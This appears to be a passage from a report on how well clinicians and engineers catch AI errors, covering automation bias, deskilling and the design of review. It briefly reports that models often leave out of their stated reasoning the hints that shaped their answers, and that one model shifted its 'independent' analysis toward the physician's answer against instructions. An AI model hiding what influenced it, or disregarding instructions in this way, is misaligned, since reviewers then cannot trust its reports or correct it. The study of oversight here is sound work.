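In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means that the average combination does better than only about 36% of the results from the better of the two alone.

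The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, which varied widely. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. Reviewing finished recommendations was only one of the many kinds of joint work in the experiments. Still, given the two analyses, it is unsafe to assume that adding a person to an accurate program makes the result more accurate.

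Trials that insert errors on purpose test review more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received the model's own advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

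Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by an average of about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of physicians consulted the model, so that average includes some who never looked at the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it.

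*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger randomised study in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 points.

Trials with inserted errors often contain far more of them than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, which could make reviewers more suspicious or more confused than usual. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead studied the mistakes an assistant made by itself. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant displayed its suggestions in about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The 17-point gap could be due to chance, and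 the assistant's manufacturer is among the researchers' affiliations. But the hidden suggestions provide a baseline that many studies lack, and they show that doctors can make the same error as the assistant without relying on it.

Some evidence is more favourable. In a cardiology trial of AMIE, an experimental language-model system, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified these fabrications, and the cardiologists and the system together made fewer errors overall.

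### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two experiments on whether human reviewers catch an AI's errors. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the other experiment, ten British mammogram readers looked for breast cancers that an AI had missed. The readers typically detected 71% of these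 cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

Many review arrangements guard only against errors of commission. Our discharge nurse sees a recommendation for every patient, but a nurse who sees only alerts has nothing to review when the program fails to raise one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the machine's judgement better than their own. Sometimes it is better. If a program is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85%, the doctor should usually accept the program's answer when they disagree. Deference becomes a bias when she has specific evidence against the output and still accepts it. People can partly tell good advice from bad. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites studies in which they agreed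 with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and in which experts were harder to mislead. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers don't always learn from experience that a system is faulty. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were actually equally sensitive, and the physicians could have worked this out from the feedback they received, but they struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

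Reviewers can also trust a program too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and did no better on average with them than without them. In the formula, too little trust raises w and too much lowers c, so a warning that makes reviewers generally more sceptical may only replace one kind of error with the other.

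### Starting from the machine's list

A reviewer can check every item on a list and still overlook what the list leaves out. In *The Competence Shadow*, a paper on safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI's draft narrows what an engineer thinks of. For example, an AI trained on general robotics might list collisions and mechanical failures as the hazards of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An engineer who starts from this list will easily think of another way the robot's arm could jam, but may not ask what a person with dementia would do when the robot beeps.

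Siddique adds three effects. Engineers spend most of their time verifying the listed hazards instead of looking for new ones. They doubt a hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis. In his model, the effects combine multiplicatively to reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed.

His example assumes that the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI 65%. The four effects reduce the engineer's ability to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of its usual level. Together they find

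0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 90%.

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. The 0.3 is especially doubtful because he assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of her time searching finds 30% as much, although the easiest hazards usually turn up first. His comparison of workflows is also uneven, because the 88% for independent work by people and AI is based on three analysts instead of one. With a single analyst, his formula gives 84%, which is impossible because she would find 85% without the AI, and the AI's findings can only add to hers.

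A company therefore can't use the numbers to choose a workflow. But if the central claim is right, engineers who start from an AI's list should find fewer of the hazards missing from it than engineers who start with a blank page, and this can be tested. The British readers' difficulty with unmarked cancers is evidence of a similar effect in another field.

### Loss of skill and lack of time

Reviewers will miss many errors if they can't do some of the work themselves, and they may lose that ability if software usually does it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Doctors at four Polish centres began to use AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures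 in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5), but it may have causes other than lost skill. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. If staff began to choose the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. The association remained after adjustment for recorded differences, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones. Sánchez adds that even a real loss might be temporary, or might come from how the centres organised the work rather than from the doctors' abilities.

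A randomised trial could assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without it. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a reason for hospitals to keep measuring unassisted performance, but not to withdraw the AI, since such software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in an earlier randomised trial.

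Reviewers who lack time can miss errors they have the skill to catch. Siddique describes managers cutting an analysis from 40 hours to 24 because the AI's draft looks complete. The finished document doesn't show the hazards that the engineers no longer have time to find, so the managers see no harm and cut the hours again. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. Using advice well can also take extra time. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant lasted 10.7% longer.

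### Whether stated reasoning helps

Many language models display their reasoning before an answer. If that reasoning is an accurate record of what produced the answer, a reviewer can look through it for the faulty step. Researchers call such a record *faithful*.

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better or worse, but a reviewer still can't assume that something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention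 it. The models that switched to a different type of argument when they justified a moral verdict are a similar reason for caution.

Reasoning can be useful without being faithful if it directs the reviewer to something she can check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem, and could increase it otherwise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the discharge program writes that the patient's husband looks after her, the nurse can ring him to check. But if it writes three paragraphs on why 6% is an acceptable risk, she has to redo most of the assessment to find a mistake.

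*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse when a model gave them a biased response, and that showing them its chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The estimates were very imprecise. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations also did not significantly protect them from wrong advice. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These findings could both be true if explanations make people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, and most advice in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed was correct.

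Citations both helped and misled physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

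| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians decided for themselves whether a source was supportive, and those already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously, so the table doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. But a real source can easily seem to support a wrong answer, for example when it describes the correct treatment for a similar disease. The reviewer therefore has to check that a source applies to this patient, as well as that it exists and matches the answer.

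### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. The policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame the official if something goes wrong.

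The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why human review may not be enough. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw alerts one at a time and got none for the cases the model missed, so reviewing individual alerts did not reveal how poor the model was.

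One reply is that hospitals can design oversight and test it like any other part of medical care. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, in case the higher detection rate hid other failures. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Although the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, it tested how well radiologists and software worked together.

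Green would accept much of this reply. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead. He objects to rules that require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works.

Testing the reviewers also can't correct a wrong goal. Reviewers at the care programme that ranked patients by expected cost could have scored perfectly by catching every error in the cost forecasts, and still passed over sick patients who cost little.

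### Designing the review

A hospital can ask its staff to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but in a trial with 70 American physicians, judging first showed no clear advantage in diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, report average scores of 85% when physicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they judged first and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

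This result is weak evidence about whether people catch errors, because the AI scored at least as well alone as either group did with it, so following it usually helped. Judging first doesn't prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all committed to an answer, yet in 15 of 23 cases they abandoned a correct one when a source seemed to support the model. But judging first does let a hospital record the first and final answers and count how often the AI's advice corrects its staff and how often it misleads them.

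The AI should also produce its analysis independently. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that their model adjusted its supposedly independent analysis towards the physician's answer, although they had instructed it not to. Withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished is more reliable than adding another instruction.

The AI could offer considerations or competing hypotheses instead of a verdict. Everett and colleagues' system listed five diagnoses and showed where its assessment differed from the physician's, and the Spanish assistant displayed a changing list of possibilities. Physicians did better with either system than without it, but neither trial compared a list with a single verdict, so the case for lists rests mainly on the argument that a person can check a consideration more easily than a conclusion. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better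 results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks, though they caution that such comparisons between studies don't establish a cause.

A randomised trial found evidence that warnings about doubtful outputs help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well in practice, because other models can probably recognise an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves.

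A hospital could measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to their normal work and removing those cases before they affect a patient. Airport security does this with images of fictitious weapons in X-rays of real bags. The trials of automation bias show that inserted errors can be used to measure over-reliance, but they don't show that inserting errors routinely would make reviewers better.

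Such a check needs many cases. If a nurse catches 16 of 40 inserted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%. To measure how often she wrongly overrules the program, the hospital also needs cases in which it knows the program is right. If she overrules 10 of 500 such cases, the true rate could be from 1.1% to 3.6%. With a catch rate of 40%, her review of the discharge program helps only if her rate of wrong overrides is below about 2.1%, so even 500 cases would not show whether it helps. Pooling several nurses' results would give a more precise estimate of whether nurse review helps overall, but not of whether each nurse's review does.

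If the AI claims that something caused an event, the reviewer can often look for something else that would be true if the claim were right, instead of judging how convincing it sounds. Unlike rereading, this check depends on what happened rather than on how well the model writes. None of the trials above measured how many more errors reviewers catch this way.

Suppose the investigators think there is a 70% chance that a technician put the strong sedative in the wrong drawer, and that the restocking log would contain a matching entry 95% of the time if this is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If they find the entry, the probability rises to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.03), or about 96%. If they don't, it falls to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.27), or about 11%, and they should look for another cause before they change how the pharmacy restocks its drawers.
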